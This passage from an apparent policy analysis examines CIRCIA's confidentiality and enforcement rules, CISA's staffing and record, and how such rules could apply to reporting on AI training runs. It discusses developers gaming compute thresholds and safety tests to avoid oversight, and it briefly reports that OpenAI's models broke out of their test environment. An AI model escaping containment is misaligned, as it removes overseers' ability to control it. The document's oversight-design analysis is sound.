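Several clauses keep reports confidential. Reports are exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and its state equivalents, so nobody can obtain one through a public records request. A company can mark its report as commercial and proprietary, using a check box that CISA plans to provide. Filing a report doesn't waive trade secret protection or a legal privilege, such as the one that covers a company's communications with its lawyers. Without that clause, a company that showed a privileged document to the government might lose the right to withhold it from others. Another clause suspends the rules on private contacts with officials who are deciding a matter, so a company can report an attack to CISA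 while CISA is writing a rule that affects the company.

Nobody can sue a company for filing a report. Courts and regulators can't accept the report as evidence, and the other side in a lawsuit can't demand a copy. The same limits apply to drafts, emails and other records that the company created only to prepare the report.

CISA must check each report immediately for signs of a continuing threat and send anonymized technical warnings to others who may be at risk. It must remove the victim's identity from information it shares with infrastructure operators or the public, but need not do so when sharing with other federal agencies. It also proposed deleting personal information unrelated to the threat. It considered banning unnecessary personal information from reports, but decided that checking for it would slow victims down.

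CISA must store reports at least as securely as the government requires for "moderate impact" systems. This is the middle of three levels and covers information whose loss would cause serious harm. The highest level covers severe or catastrophic harm, and it arguably should apply to a collection of reports on weaknesses that companies haven't yet repaired. The law allows CISA to exceed the minimum, but the proposal commits it only to the middle level.

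### The limits of the protections

The immunity covers only lawsuits based solely on the filing of a report. Suppose hackers steal patient records through a server that a hospital failed to update, and the hospital reports the theft. Patients can't sue the hospital for reporting the theft, which few would want to do, but they can still sue it for failing to update the server.

The exclusion from evidence is more useful, but it covers only the report itself. The patient's lawyers can't obtain the report, but they can demand the forensic study that the hospital commissioned to find out what happened, even if staff copied parts of it into the report. CISA applies the same distinction to criminal investigations, where agents can't attach a report to a warrant application but can rely on the facts in it. In practice, the clause mainly protects the hurried first account that a company writes within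 72 hours, which may contain embarrassing mistakes.

The bar on regulatory use matters more to most companies. Federal, state, local and tribal governments can't use information about an incident that they obtained "solely" through a company's report to CISA to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. A regulator that learns the same facts from a newspaper or through its own reporting rule can act on them.

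The bar has two exceptions. Regulators can use reports made to CISA to inform general cybersecurity regulations, so reports from 20 water utilities could help justify a new rule for all water utilities, but not a fine for any of the 20. The bar also does not apply if a regulator lets companies meet its reporting requirement by reporting to CISA. Pipeline operators already do this under the TSA directives, and CISA expects TSA will be able to use their reports for regulation.

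The second exception conflicts with harmonization. A company that files one report for two agencies saves some work but loses the bar on using the report to regulate it. It also loses the bar if it uses CIRCIA's exemption for substantially similar reports and reports to another agency instead, because that agency collects the information under its own powers. A company with reason to fear its regulator may therefore prefer to file a separate report with each agency.

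### From a request to a subpoena

CISA can begin enforcement when it has reason to believe that a company failed to report an incident or a ransom payment. Its evidence could be a news story or information from another agency. Section 681d of the U.S. Code and the proposed rule set out these steps:

1. CISA asks the company for information. The company can't appeal the request.
2. If CISA has no adequate answer after 72 hours, its director may issue a subpoena, a legal order to provide the information. The director can't delegate this power. The company has seven days to ask the director to withdraw the subpoena.
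3. If the company doesn't comply, the director may refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.
4. The court can punish a refusal as contempt, which can mean a fine or jail.

Before using its powers under section 681d, CISA has to consider how hard it was to tell that the incident was reportable and what the company knew about the rules. The section doesn't apply to state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

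A company could also lose federal business. Congress told CISA to write procedures for "other available enforcement mechanisms", including suspension and debarment, which temporarily exclude a company from government contracts. Under the proposed rule, CISA's director would have to refer cases that may warrant exclusion to the DHS official who decides them. The director could also inform the officials in charge of the company's existing contracts.

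Lying to CISA carries a much heavier penalty than saying nothing. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement in a report can go to prison for up to five years, or eight if the matter involves terrorism. If a company makes an honest mistake and later corrects it, CISA wouldn't treat the mistake as a false statement.

### What a company loses by waiting for a subpoena

A company that answers CISA's first request gets all the protections of section 681e. If it waits for a subpoena, the director may pass its answers to the Attorney General or a federal regulator, who can use them to prosecute or penalize the company.

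CISA proposed to go further and remove every section 681e protection from subpoenaed information, including the exemption from public-records laws and the exclusion from evidence. It argued that Congress hadn't explicitly extended these protections to subpoenaed information, and it hoped the prospect of losing them would persuade companies to cooperate earlier. A company might challenge this in court, since the statute excludes from evidence any report submitted "pursuant to this part", and the subpoena power is in the same part.

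The threat of a subpoena gives companies a good reason to answer CISA but much less reason to report before CISA asks. Suppose a company must report a ransomware attack by 4 March 2027 but doesn't. A newspaper reveals the attack on 12 April, CISA asks about it the next day, and the company answers in full on 15 April, six weeks late. The law treats this answer as if it had arrived through the normal reporting procedure, so the company gets the same protections as one that reported on time. A company that expects its attack to stay secret may therefore decide to wait. CISA can't easily fix this in the final rule, because the statute requires it to treat the answer that way.

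### Whether the penalties are too weak

A 2021 Senate bill by Mark Warner, Marco Rubio and Susan Collins was much tougher than CIRCIA. It would have allowed fines of up to 0.5% of a company's annual revenue for each day of a violation. A company with revenue of $2 billion could have owed up to $420 million for reporting six weeks late, while under CIRCIA it would owe nothing.

The argument for fines is that a victim risks little by not reporting an attack. CISA may never learn of the attack, and if it does, the victim can still answer CISA's request for information and keep its protections. Exclusion from federal contracts is a serious threat to a defense supplier but hardly matters to a supermarket chain. The government may also hesitate to exclude a company whose products it depends on.

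The case against fines is that the company is the victim of a crime, and CISA wants it to ask for help. If a late or incomplete report could cost millions, lawyers would control what the security team tells the government. Companies would also report trivial incidents even more often, to be safe. Fining a company for misjudging a term as vague as "substantial" would also be harsh.

These are good reasons not to punish honest mistakes, but they don't justify letting a company off when it knows it has to report an attack and hides it. Congress could have limited fines to such cases. Nobody knows yet how often they will occur.

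Most of the case against fines wouldn't apply to reports on AI training runs. Unlike a hacked company, a developer that starts a training run isn't a victim, and it is less likely to make an honest mistake about whether it must report. It could also gain more by hiding the run. California's AI law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the AI Kill Switch Act would also impose fines. A fixed $1 million would mean little to a company that spends billions on chips, so a fine based on a percentage of revenue would probably be a better deterrent.

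CIRCIA's enforcement steps would also be slow for overseeing AI training runs. If CISA noticed an unreported 87-day run in its second week, the request and the time to appeal a subpoena would take at least ten days, and a court case could take months. The run might well be over before a judge ordered the developer to describe it. An AI law could shorten the process by making failure to file an offense, without requiring a request or subpoena first.

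### The 2015 information-sharing law

Companies send CIRCIA reports to the government after an attack. They also exchange technical warnings, such as the address of a malicious website, with each other and with the government before attacks succeed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects this voluntary exchange. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the law shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, and exempts what they share from disclosure. Companies must remove personal information before sharing. The law has its own bar on using the shared information for regulation, and it explicitly imposes no duty to share.

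Unlike CIRCIA's protections, those in the 2015 law have an expiry date. The law originally ran until 30 September 2025, and Congress let it lapse during the government shutdown that followed. The act that ended the shutdown revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. On 3 February, after a second lapse of a few days, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* described that extension as retroactive to the original expiry. A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

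Hardly anyone in the debate opposes the information sharing law itself. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew it for ten years in the annual defense bill, arguing that AI now lets attackers exploit weaknesses at machine speed. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill included the renewal but the Senate version didn't. The Trump administration also supports a long-term extension, as Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026) reported in May.

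The main obstacle to a long-term renewal of the 2015 law is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wants any such renewal to ban government pressure to restrict speech on social media, a response to CISA's earlier work on disinformation. The law shares the agency's initials, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, but the law expires before then unless Congress extends it again.

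### What temporary protection does to sharing

During the first lapse, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advised companies to check immediately whether they could keep sharing threat information and to prepare for another lapse. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the protections companies might share less, and that the market for some security services could collapse.

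The lapse does not seem to have dramatically reduced the sharing of threat information. Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, through which health organizations share such information, said the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a similar group for security companies, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" either. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share and others from sharing more.

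Weiss and Daniel both want Congress to renew the law, so they had no obvious reason to play down the damage. But their evidence is limited, because neither gave figures and both run established groups whose members already have agreements and are used to working together. The lapses were also short, and companies could expect Congress to end them, so a permanent expiry might have a larger effect.

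Daniel's remark about newcomers is probably more relevant to AI. Most developers have little experience sending confidential reports to DHS, so they resemble the organizations that hesitated more than the ones that carried on. If reporting were mandatory, they couldn't refuse to report, but they could say as little about a dangerous model as the law allowed if they weren't sure the report would still be confidential months later.

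Congress could address part of this by permanently protecting anything a company submits while the protections are in force, as the 2015 law does for information shared before that law expires. Congress could also make the protections and the reporting duty expire on the same date, so that companies never have to report without protection.

The 2015 law would not protect a routine training report, because it covers only technical signs of cyber threats and defenses against them. Daniel wants Congress to update the law's definitions to cover AI-related threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. That change would help a developer warn others about such an attack, but the law still wouldn't cover compute figures or safety tests.

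### A training-run report under section 681e

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose run of 3 × 10^26 operations ends on 27 May 2027, sends CISA a report in June. The report gives the total compute, the location of the chips and the developer's safety test results. The tests show that the model can help an amateur through several difficult steps of making a dangerous pathogen.

As CIRCIA stands, section 681e wouldn't protect an AI developer's report on a training run's compute and test results. The section covers required reports on cyber incidents and ransom payments, voluntary reports on the same subjects, and extra information that a company adds to a required report to help the government understand cyber threats. If hackers stole the model, the developer could perhaps protect the compute figures and test results by including them in its report on the theft.

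Congress might try to solve this by adding training runs to what companies must report under section 681b. Some protections would then apply because they cover any report under that section, but others mention only cyber incidents and ransom payments.

| Protection | What the wording covers | Would it protect the training report? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on government use | Information provided under 681b or 681c | Yes |
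| Minimum storage security | Reports under 681b | Yes |
| Anonymity when CISA shares outside government | Reports under 681b | Yes |
| Exclusion from evidence | Any report under CIRCIA | Yes |
| Immunity from lawsuits over filing | Cyber incident and ransom payment reports | No |
| Exemption from public-records laws | Reports describing cyber incidents or ransom payments | No |
| No waiver of privilege or trade secrets | Reports describing cyber incidents or ransom payments | No |
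| Bar on regulatory use | Information about a cyber incident or ransom payment | No |

The missing exemption from public-records laws would worry developers most, because a competitor could request the report. The ordinary exemption for confidential business information would probably cover the compute figures and perhaps the test results, but CISA might have to defend withholding them in court. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that exempts the reports. California exempts its own AI incident reports from the state's public-records law.

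Some protections that would apply don't suit the report. Under the limits on government use, CISA could use the report to respond to a "specific threat" of death, but a test result shows what a model could do for any user, which may not be specific enough. CISA might then be unable to show the result to biosecurity experts in another department. Removing the developer's name would do little to hide its identity, because so few companies train models of this size. The storage standard also seems too low, since a detailed account of how testers got the model to help with a pathogen could be catastrophic if a malicious person obtained it.

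The exclusion from evidence would work better. Someone harmed by the model couldn't use the report in court but could still demand the developer's original test records, because the developer didn't create them only for the report. The developer could therefore write frankly to CISA without gaining a way to hide what it knew.

### Candor and the power to act

The hardest protection to adapt is the bar on using a report to regulate the company that filed it. The government gives up fairly little by accepting this bar in CIRCIA, because the hackers are the main danger and the government can pursue them and warn others without regulating the victim. When a company reports on AI training, the danger may come from its own model, and the government would have to direct any order to delay the model's release or strengthen its safeguards at that company.

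Suppose the developer in the example also says it will release the model in two weeks. If Congress copied CIRCIA's bar, officials could warn public health agencies and urge the developer to wait, but they couldn't use the report to order a delay. To order one, they would have to find the same facts another way, perhaps by testing the model themselves, and two weeks might not be enough.

Removing the bar could discourage developers from testing thoroughly. The government can verify compute figures independently, but test results depend on how thoroughly the developer looks for problems. A developer that expects an alarming result to delay its release could run fewer tests, or stop after the first reassuring result. Its report would be true, so the penalty for false statements wouldn't apply.

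It's hard to say how much more candid developers would be with a bar on using their reports against them. CISA has no experience with mandatory CIRCIA reports, and we can learn little from the lapses of the 2015 law about companies that fear a regulator. OpenAI published an unflattering account of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, but no federal agency then had clear power to penalize it for what it disclosed. It might have written less if the account could have led to an order to stop training.

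One compromise is to let the overseer act on only some parts of the report. It could use the compute figures, dates and locations, which it can verify, but not the test results, which depend on candor. This would probably make the test results franker, but in the example those results are what officials need to act on.

Another option is to ban penalties for what a company honestly reports but allow protective orders. The overseer could delay the release in the example or require better safeguards, but it couldn't fine the developer for having trained a dangerous model. It could still fine developers for missing, late or false reports. Aviation has a partial precedent. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. But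 NASA removes names from the reports, which wouldn't work for AI developers.

This compromise also doesn't remove the developer's larger fear, which is delay. If the developer expects to earn $500 million a month from the model, a two-month delay would cost it $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine, so it would still have a strong reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities.

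Congress could also lift the prohibition only when a result crosses a defined danger level. Developers would know in advance which findings could lead to an order, and could speak freely about the rest. But they would have an incentive to design tests that produce results just below that level, so outside testers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would need to repeat the most important tests.

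A temporary bar on using reported results against a developer might suit problems that the developer can fix. The bar could last for 60 days after the report, and the developer couldn't release the model during that time. This would give the developer time to improve the safeguards and test them again. The bar would do little about a model that is already dangerous inside the company, for example because hackers could steal it or it might break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did. The overseer would need an exception for those cases.

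Separating the office that receives reports from the one that regulates would reassure some developers. The receiving office could share information with the regulator only when it found a specific danger, much as CISA's director decides whether to pass on subpoenaed information. But a developer with a dangerous model would have to assume the office would share its report, so the separation would help least in the most important cases.

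The best of these options is probably to allow protective orders, bar penalties for honest reporting, and require every developer above the compute threshold to run a list of tests. The required tests would make it harder for developers to avoid discovering problems, and the overseer could punish a developer for skipping a test without punishing it for the result. The list would need frequent updates, and a determined developer could still run the tests carelessly. But officials could act on the report in the example before the model's release.

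Congress would also have to decide how to treat an AI incident that is a cyber incident too. If hackers steal a model's weights, the existing bar prevents any regulator from using the developer's CIRCIA report on the theft to order better security. An AI overseer could get around the bar by requiring its own report on the theft, or by accepting the CIRCIA report in place of its own, which would trigger the exception. If the overseer were part of CISA, the agency could hold two reports on the same theft and be allowed to act on only one of them.

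## CISA's staff, funding and record as a regulator

A better-drafted law could avoid many of CIRCIA's problems, but some agency would still have to read the reports and act on them. CISA has lost about a third of its staff since 2024 and has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. It has run one large reporting program for chemical facilities that took effect. That program started badly, improved, and ended when Congress let its legal authority expire.

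### Staff and budget

| Date | CISA employees |
|---|---|
| End of September 2022 | 2,671 |
| End of September 2024 | 3,395 |
| End of September 2025 | 3,178 |
| 11 February 2026 | 2,341 |
| End of March 2026 | 2,285 |

The February figure comes from testimony by Gottumukkala (2026), then acting director, in *Oversight Hearing*. The others come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The September 2025 figure probably includes employees who had agreed to resign and were on paid leave until the end of the year, so the real decline came earlier than the table shows. A letter from House Democrats, published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), cited press reports that nearly 1,000 people had left or stopped active work by mid-2025.

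The administration first defended the smaller workforce and then began to rebuild it. Gottumukkala told a House hearing that CISA needed "not a larger" workforce but "a more capable and skilled one", according to HSToday's *Acting CISA Chief Defends Workforce Cuts, Declares Agency ‘Back on Mission’*. In March 2026 the next acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people. By September about 250 were due to join, Cybersecurity Dive reported. If all of them joined and nobody had left since March, CISA would have about 2,535 employees, a quarter fewer than in September 2024.

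Congress didn't force these cuts. CISA's annual funding fell only 9%, from $2.87 billion in fiscal 2025 to $2.61 billion in fiscal 2026. (Matishak and Smalley, in a November article on CISA's new nominee, wrote that its budget had fallen by "billions", which can't be right for an agency this size.) Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said the 2026 budget could support up to 3,400 employees, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. That is about 1,100 more than CISA had in March.

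Appropriators also tried to stop the decline. Their January 2026 agreement on DHS funding included $20 million to fill critical positions at CISA, Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported. An accompanying statement told the agency not to cut so many staff that it couldn't carry out its legal duties, according to CyberScoop. Such statements don't have the force of law, though agencies usually follow them. Most of the departures had already happened by then, and some staff had reportedly moved to immigration work elsewhere in DHS, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026).

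The administration has proposed 2,865 positions for CISA in fiscal 2027. That is 867 fewer positions than the agency had in 2025, but 580 more than the number of people who worked there in March, so CISA would have to hire to fill them even if Congress accepted the cut.

### Money for cyber incident reports

Easterly (2024), then CISA's director, told House appropriators that the agency wanted $116 million in fiscal 2025 to prepare for CIRCIA. This is close to the $109 million a year implied by CISA's estimate of the rule's cost to the government. The plan included 122 new employees to help process reports, according to Potomac Officers Club's *CISA Requests $116M to Fund Cyber Incident Reporting Initiative*. With about 26,000 reports a year, each new employee would handle roughly four a week. That seems manageable if software sorts the reports first and most need little follow-up.

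It is unclear how much of the $116 million CISA received. Congress funded DHS that year through a continuing resolution, which broadly extends the previous year's spending, so CISA may not have received the full increase. The Congressional Research Service's totals for the agency don't list CIRCIA funding separately.

CIRCIA has since fared better than most of CISA's work. The administration's 2027 request would give it more money, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026). But the people who process reports depend on the rest of the agency. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the same request would cut funding by 55% for the system that combines cyber threat data from across CISA, and remove 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities. CISA could then receive more reports but be less able to compare them with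 other data or help the victims.

### A vacant director's post

By early December 2026, CISA had gone more than 22 months without a confirmed director. President Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026. On 9 November the president nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data analytics company Palantir (Matishak and Smalley, 2026, *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*).

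LoSapio gave senators only general answers about how he would rebuild the agency, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (2026). Two senators, the Democrat Ron Wyden and the Republican Thom Tillis, plan to delay his confirmation because of his remarks about the January 6 attack on the Capitol, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (2026). A delay may slow hiring, since Mullin said in June that rebuilding the workforce would take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirms a director.

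An acting director can do most of the director's job, and Andersen has won praise in the role. But federal law limits how long anyone can serve as acting director, and his time was running out in early November, according to *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026). This could affect enforcement, because CIRCIA lets only the director issue a subpoena. When nobody can legally act as director, such duties generally pass to the head of the department. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who also runs immigration enforcement and disaster relief, might then have to approve each subpoena personally.

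### What stops when DHS runs out of money

Three days before DHS funding lapsed in February 2026, Gottumukkala said that CISA planned to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees at work without pay during a lapse. They would run the 24-hour operations center, respond to imminent threats, share urgent information about incidents and weaknesses, and maintain the security services that other agencies use. CISA would stop planning strategy, writing security guidance and developing new technical tools.

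If CIRCIA reporting had been in force during the lapse, the operations center could presumably have received urgent reports and sent warnings. Reports on AI training runs would probably have received less attention. During a lapse, staff may do only what is needed to protect life or property, and Gottumukkala said preventive work was harder to justify under that test. A report that a company plans to train a large model doesn't describe an imminent threat. The developer in the earlier example could have completed most of its 87-day run during the 76-day lapse, before anyone read its first report.

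### The chemical facility program

DHS began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them near people's homes. A facility that held any of 322 listed chemicals above a set quantity or concentration had to file a survey, called a Top-Screen, describing the chemicals, how it stored them and the layout of the site.

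DHS used the surveys to decide which facilities were high-risk. Those facilities had to submit an assessment of their weaknesses and a plan to meet 18 security standards, which covered areas from fences to computer networks. They also had to make sure the government checked workers and unescorted visitors with access to sensitive areas against its terrorist watchlist. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and CISA could order a facility to correct problems.

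By January 2015, 36,811 facilities had filed a survey. In 2023, about 3,200 facilities counted as high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit published in September 2026. CIRCIA would cover about 100 times as many entities.

DHS wrote the rule quickly but struggled to run the program. In 2013, six years after the program began, GAO found that DHS had a backlog of seven to nine years in reviewing security plans. About 900 plans remained in 2015, and DHS later cleared them all. The program had cost about $911 million by the end of fiscal 2018, an average of $76 million a year.

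Facilities also gave DHS inaccurate information. They had to calculate how far a toxic cloud could spread from their site and still seriously injure people, and DHS initially accepted their answers. GAO recalculated the distance for a random sample of 475 facilities and estimated that about 4,200 nationwide had miscalculated it. In 2016 DHS began doing the calculation itself. It also compared its list of facilities with records from other agencies and states, and found about 1,000 more facilities that should have filed a survey.

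The program improved mainly because auditors kept finding faults and DHS fixed most of them. This is more encouraging than CISA's record on CIRCIA, but the improvement took most of a decade. An AI overseer would have much less time to learn, because even a one-year backlog could last longer than the models in the reports stay on the market.

### How the program ended

The program's authority was always temporary, and Congress had renewed it several times. In July 2023 the House voted almost unanimously to renew it again. In the Senate, Rand Paul blocked a quick vote, partly because he wanted to know whether the program duplicated others. The authority expired, and since 28 July CISA has been unable to require surveys, inspect facilities or enforce their security plans (CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*).

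The lapse also ended the watchlist checks. CISA had been continuously checking about 500,000 people, and over the program's life it identified 13 who were on the list. CISA officials told GAO that industry had described the program's end as a significant risk, so in this case regulated companies wanted to keep their regulator.

CISA also lost much of what it had learned. GAO found that CISA no longer kept data on past inspections and violations in a form auditors could rely on. The number of active staff supporting chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, mostly because of the wider cuts. The administration's 2027 budget would abolish the 223 chemical inspection positions that still formally exist.

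GAO spoke to six chemical companies, three trade associations and an industry council about the change. They said their trust in CISA had eroded as the officials they knew left. They had been able to discuss weaknesses openly with those officials without fear of sanctions. These interviews don't represent the whole industry, but they are relevant to whether AI developers would be candid with a regulator. CISA had the power to act against these companies and still got frank answers, apparently because its staff knew the facilities well and had earned the companies' trust over years. An AI office with high turnover would have difficulty building the same knowledge and trust.

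### The 2024 intrusion

After the program ended, CISA still held 16 years of submissions. On 23 January 2024 an intruder got into a remote-access device made by Ivanti and connected to the system storing them. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect the same product against known flaws.

CISA (2024) told the affected companies in a letter that the intruder had installed a web shell, a hidden program for sending commands to a device over the internet, and used it several times over two days. CISA discovered the activity on 26 January, took the system offline and began an investigation. It found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the device or copied any data. The submissions were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access didn't include access to the keys.

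But CISA couldn't rule out that the intruder had seen the chemical surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans, account details and personal information submitted for watchlist checks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA notified organizations representing more than 100,000 people. The agency had never collected those people's addresses, so it asked the organizations to warn them.

CISA's letter is dated 20 June, nearly five months after it discovered the intrusion. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* noted that the outlet first reported the attack in March. CISA confirmed then it had taken two systems offline.

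The encryption seems to have worked, and many well-defended organizations had trouble with the same Ivanti flaws. CISA's slow notice is harder to justify, because a facility that had described its weakest points to the government needed to know quickly that someone else might have read the description. CISA could also have moved the old submissions off internet-connected systems once the program ended, unless it still needed them there.

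### Political objections to CISA

Many Republicans distrust CISA because it worked with technology companies to counter online misinformation during the 2020 election. They say this work singled out conservatives and infringed on free speech. The White House wrote in explaining its 2027 budget that CISA had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems", according to SecurityWeek's *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million*.

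The Democratic congressman Bennie Thompson said that in 2023 CISA spent only $2 million on countering information operations, less than a thousandth of its budget. He told CyberScoop that the work began at the request of congressional Republicans during the first Trump administration. CISA said it had ended the work before President Biden left office.

This dispute has affected the administration's proposals more than Congress's spending. The administration requested $2.38 billion for CISA in fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $227 million more than that. The administration's 2027 request is $118 million below what Congress provided for 2026. The White House called the proposed cut $707 million, apparently because it measured from a different baseline. Although the administration wants to close CISA's election program, Congress set aside $39.6 million for election security, according to Nextgov/FCW's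 *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026).

Opponents have had more success opposing CISA's legal authorities, because a single senator can hold up a renewal when time is short. Paul's demands about speech have limited the 2015 information-sharing law to short extensions. He objected to the chemical program for a different reason, and that objection had a more lasting effect.

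Democrats will control both houses from January. Maggie Hassan, who will take over Paul's committee, asked LoSapio at his hearing about his plans for the agency. House Democrats have asked GAO to examine how the staff cuts have affected CISA. But Democrats can't make the president fill vacant positions, and a future Republican majority may still hold the 2020 election against CISA.

### What training-run reports would demand

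CISA would need far fewer people for AI reports than for cyber incidents. If 15 developers each carried out three reportable training runs a year and filed four reports on each run, CISA would receive 180 reports a year, compared with 26,000 cyber incident reports from a pool of 316,244 organizations. With a team of 30, one person could spend two months on each report.

The team would need skills that CISA has little obvious reason to have. For example, a developer might run 100,000 H100 chips for 87 days and report 9 × 10^25 operations, just below a threshold of 10^26. A clerk would simply file the form, but an engineer would notice that the chips could have performed about 7.5 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the developer claims to have used only 12% of their capacity. Since 40% is more typical, the engineer would ask why. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as long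 interruptions, but the team needs someone who knows enough to ask. DHS learned that it needed this kind of expertise when chemical companies miscalculated the spread of toxic clouds.

Test results are harder to interpret than compute figures. If a developer reported that its model had helped amateurs with several steps of making a pathogen, CISA would have to judge whether those steps were the difficult ones, whether the testers had tried hard enough, and whether the safeguards would hold. This would take biologists, security specialists and people who have trained large models. CISA could borrow some of them from other agencies if the law let it share the reports.

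Recent decisions have left CISA poorly placed to recruit such people. By May 2026 it hadn't replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and it didn't get early access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The 2027 budget request would cut $18 million from the fund CISA uses to raise pay for cybersecurity staff and $33 million from the budget for DHS's AI specialists and related development staff. AI companies can pay far more than the government, so an overseer would probably need special salary rules.

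The small number of reports would make them easier to protect. CISA has to accept urgent cyber reports through a website, but it could keep 180 AI reports on computers with no internet connection and let only a few dozen people read them. The 2024 intruder could not have reached such a system through a remote-access device. An AI law could also require the agency to delete the most sensitive details after a fixed period, or move them offline if its authority expired.

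### Whether the problems would follow the task

This record could be read as a reason to send AI reports elsewhere. CISA has too few people for its present duties, no permanent leader and little AI expertise. The last time it held sensitive reports from industry, someone broke into the system. CIRCIA will also take up much of its attention for the next few years, and a small AI team could easily lose staff to it during a wave of ransomware attacks.

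CISA's defenders can answer that much of this was outside its control. Congress let the chemical program expire after DHS had fixed many of its early faults, and also let the department's funding lapse. The Senate has not confirmed a director. If Congress made another department responsible for AI reporting, with the same temporary authority and annual funding, that department could have the same problems.

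The defenders are right about the chemical program, since any department's authority can lapse if the law has an expiry date. They are less convincing about staff. The administration chose to shrink CISA while Congress was offering enough money for a much larger workforce. A president could do the same to an AI office in any department, but the dispute over misinformation made CISA an especially likely target, and another department wouldn't inherit that dispute. DHS and CISA were themselves responsible for the backlog in the chemical program and the slow notice after the break-in.

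The 2026 funding lapse was also specific to DHS, but Congress could protect a small office from the next one by funding it several years in advance. In 2025 Congress gave seven other parts of the department $191 billion outside the annual budget, most of it available until the end of fiscal 2029. An AI team of 30 might cost $10 million a year, or $50 million for five years, assuming about $330,000 per person for pay, equipment and secure offices. Congress could also make the reporting authority permanent and write a minimum number of staff into the law, since CISA's appropriators put their 2026 staffing instruction only in an accompanying statement.

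## The AI Kill Switch Act, which would give CISA AI rules to write

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would put CISA in charge of overseeing large AI systems without giving it money or staff for the job. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would require the biggest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents, and it would let DHS order a shutdown. The bill would add a section to title XXII of the Homeland Security Act, which also contains CIRCIA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through CISA's director.

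The details here come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a copy stamped 13 July that Lieu's office published. The bill was introduced ten days later, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same main figures for that version.

### Which companies the bill covers

A company would be a covered entity if it meets all three of these tests:

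- it operates an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system;
- it offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

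The tests would cover some companies that don't train models. For example, a company that earns $600 million a year from a coding tool built on another developer's model operates a product that incorporates the model. It could cut off its own customers but couldn't stop the model from running on the developer's servers.

The revenue test is harder to apply to a company that gives its AI away, such as a search engine that shows AI answers next to advertisements. CISA would have to decide how much of the advertising revenue comes from the model. The bill would not cover a new lab with billions of dollars from investors but no sales, and CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule might not either.

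The $500 million has to come from "such technology", which also creates a timing problem if the phrase means one particular model. A model released in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer would have no obligations for it until 2028, when a newer model would probably have replaced it. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from all of a company's large AI systems, and CISA could settle the point by rule.

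### How many operations $100 million buys

The bill sets its threshold in dollars, while Commerce's 2024 proposal and California's law use 10^26 operations. The two can be compared if we assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its maximum speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Then $100 million pays for 50 million chip-hours at about 1.44 × 10^18 operations each, for a total of 7.2 × 10^25, or 72% of 10^26. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million.

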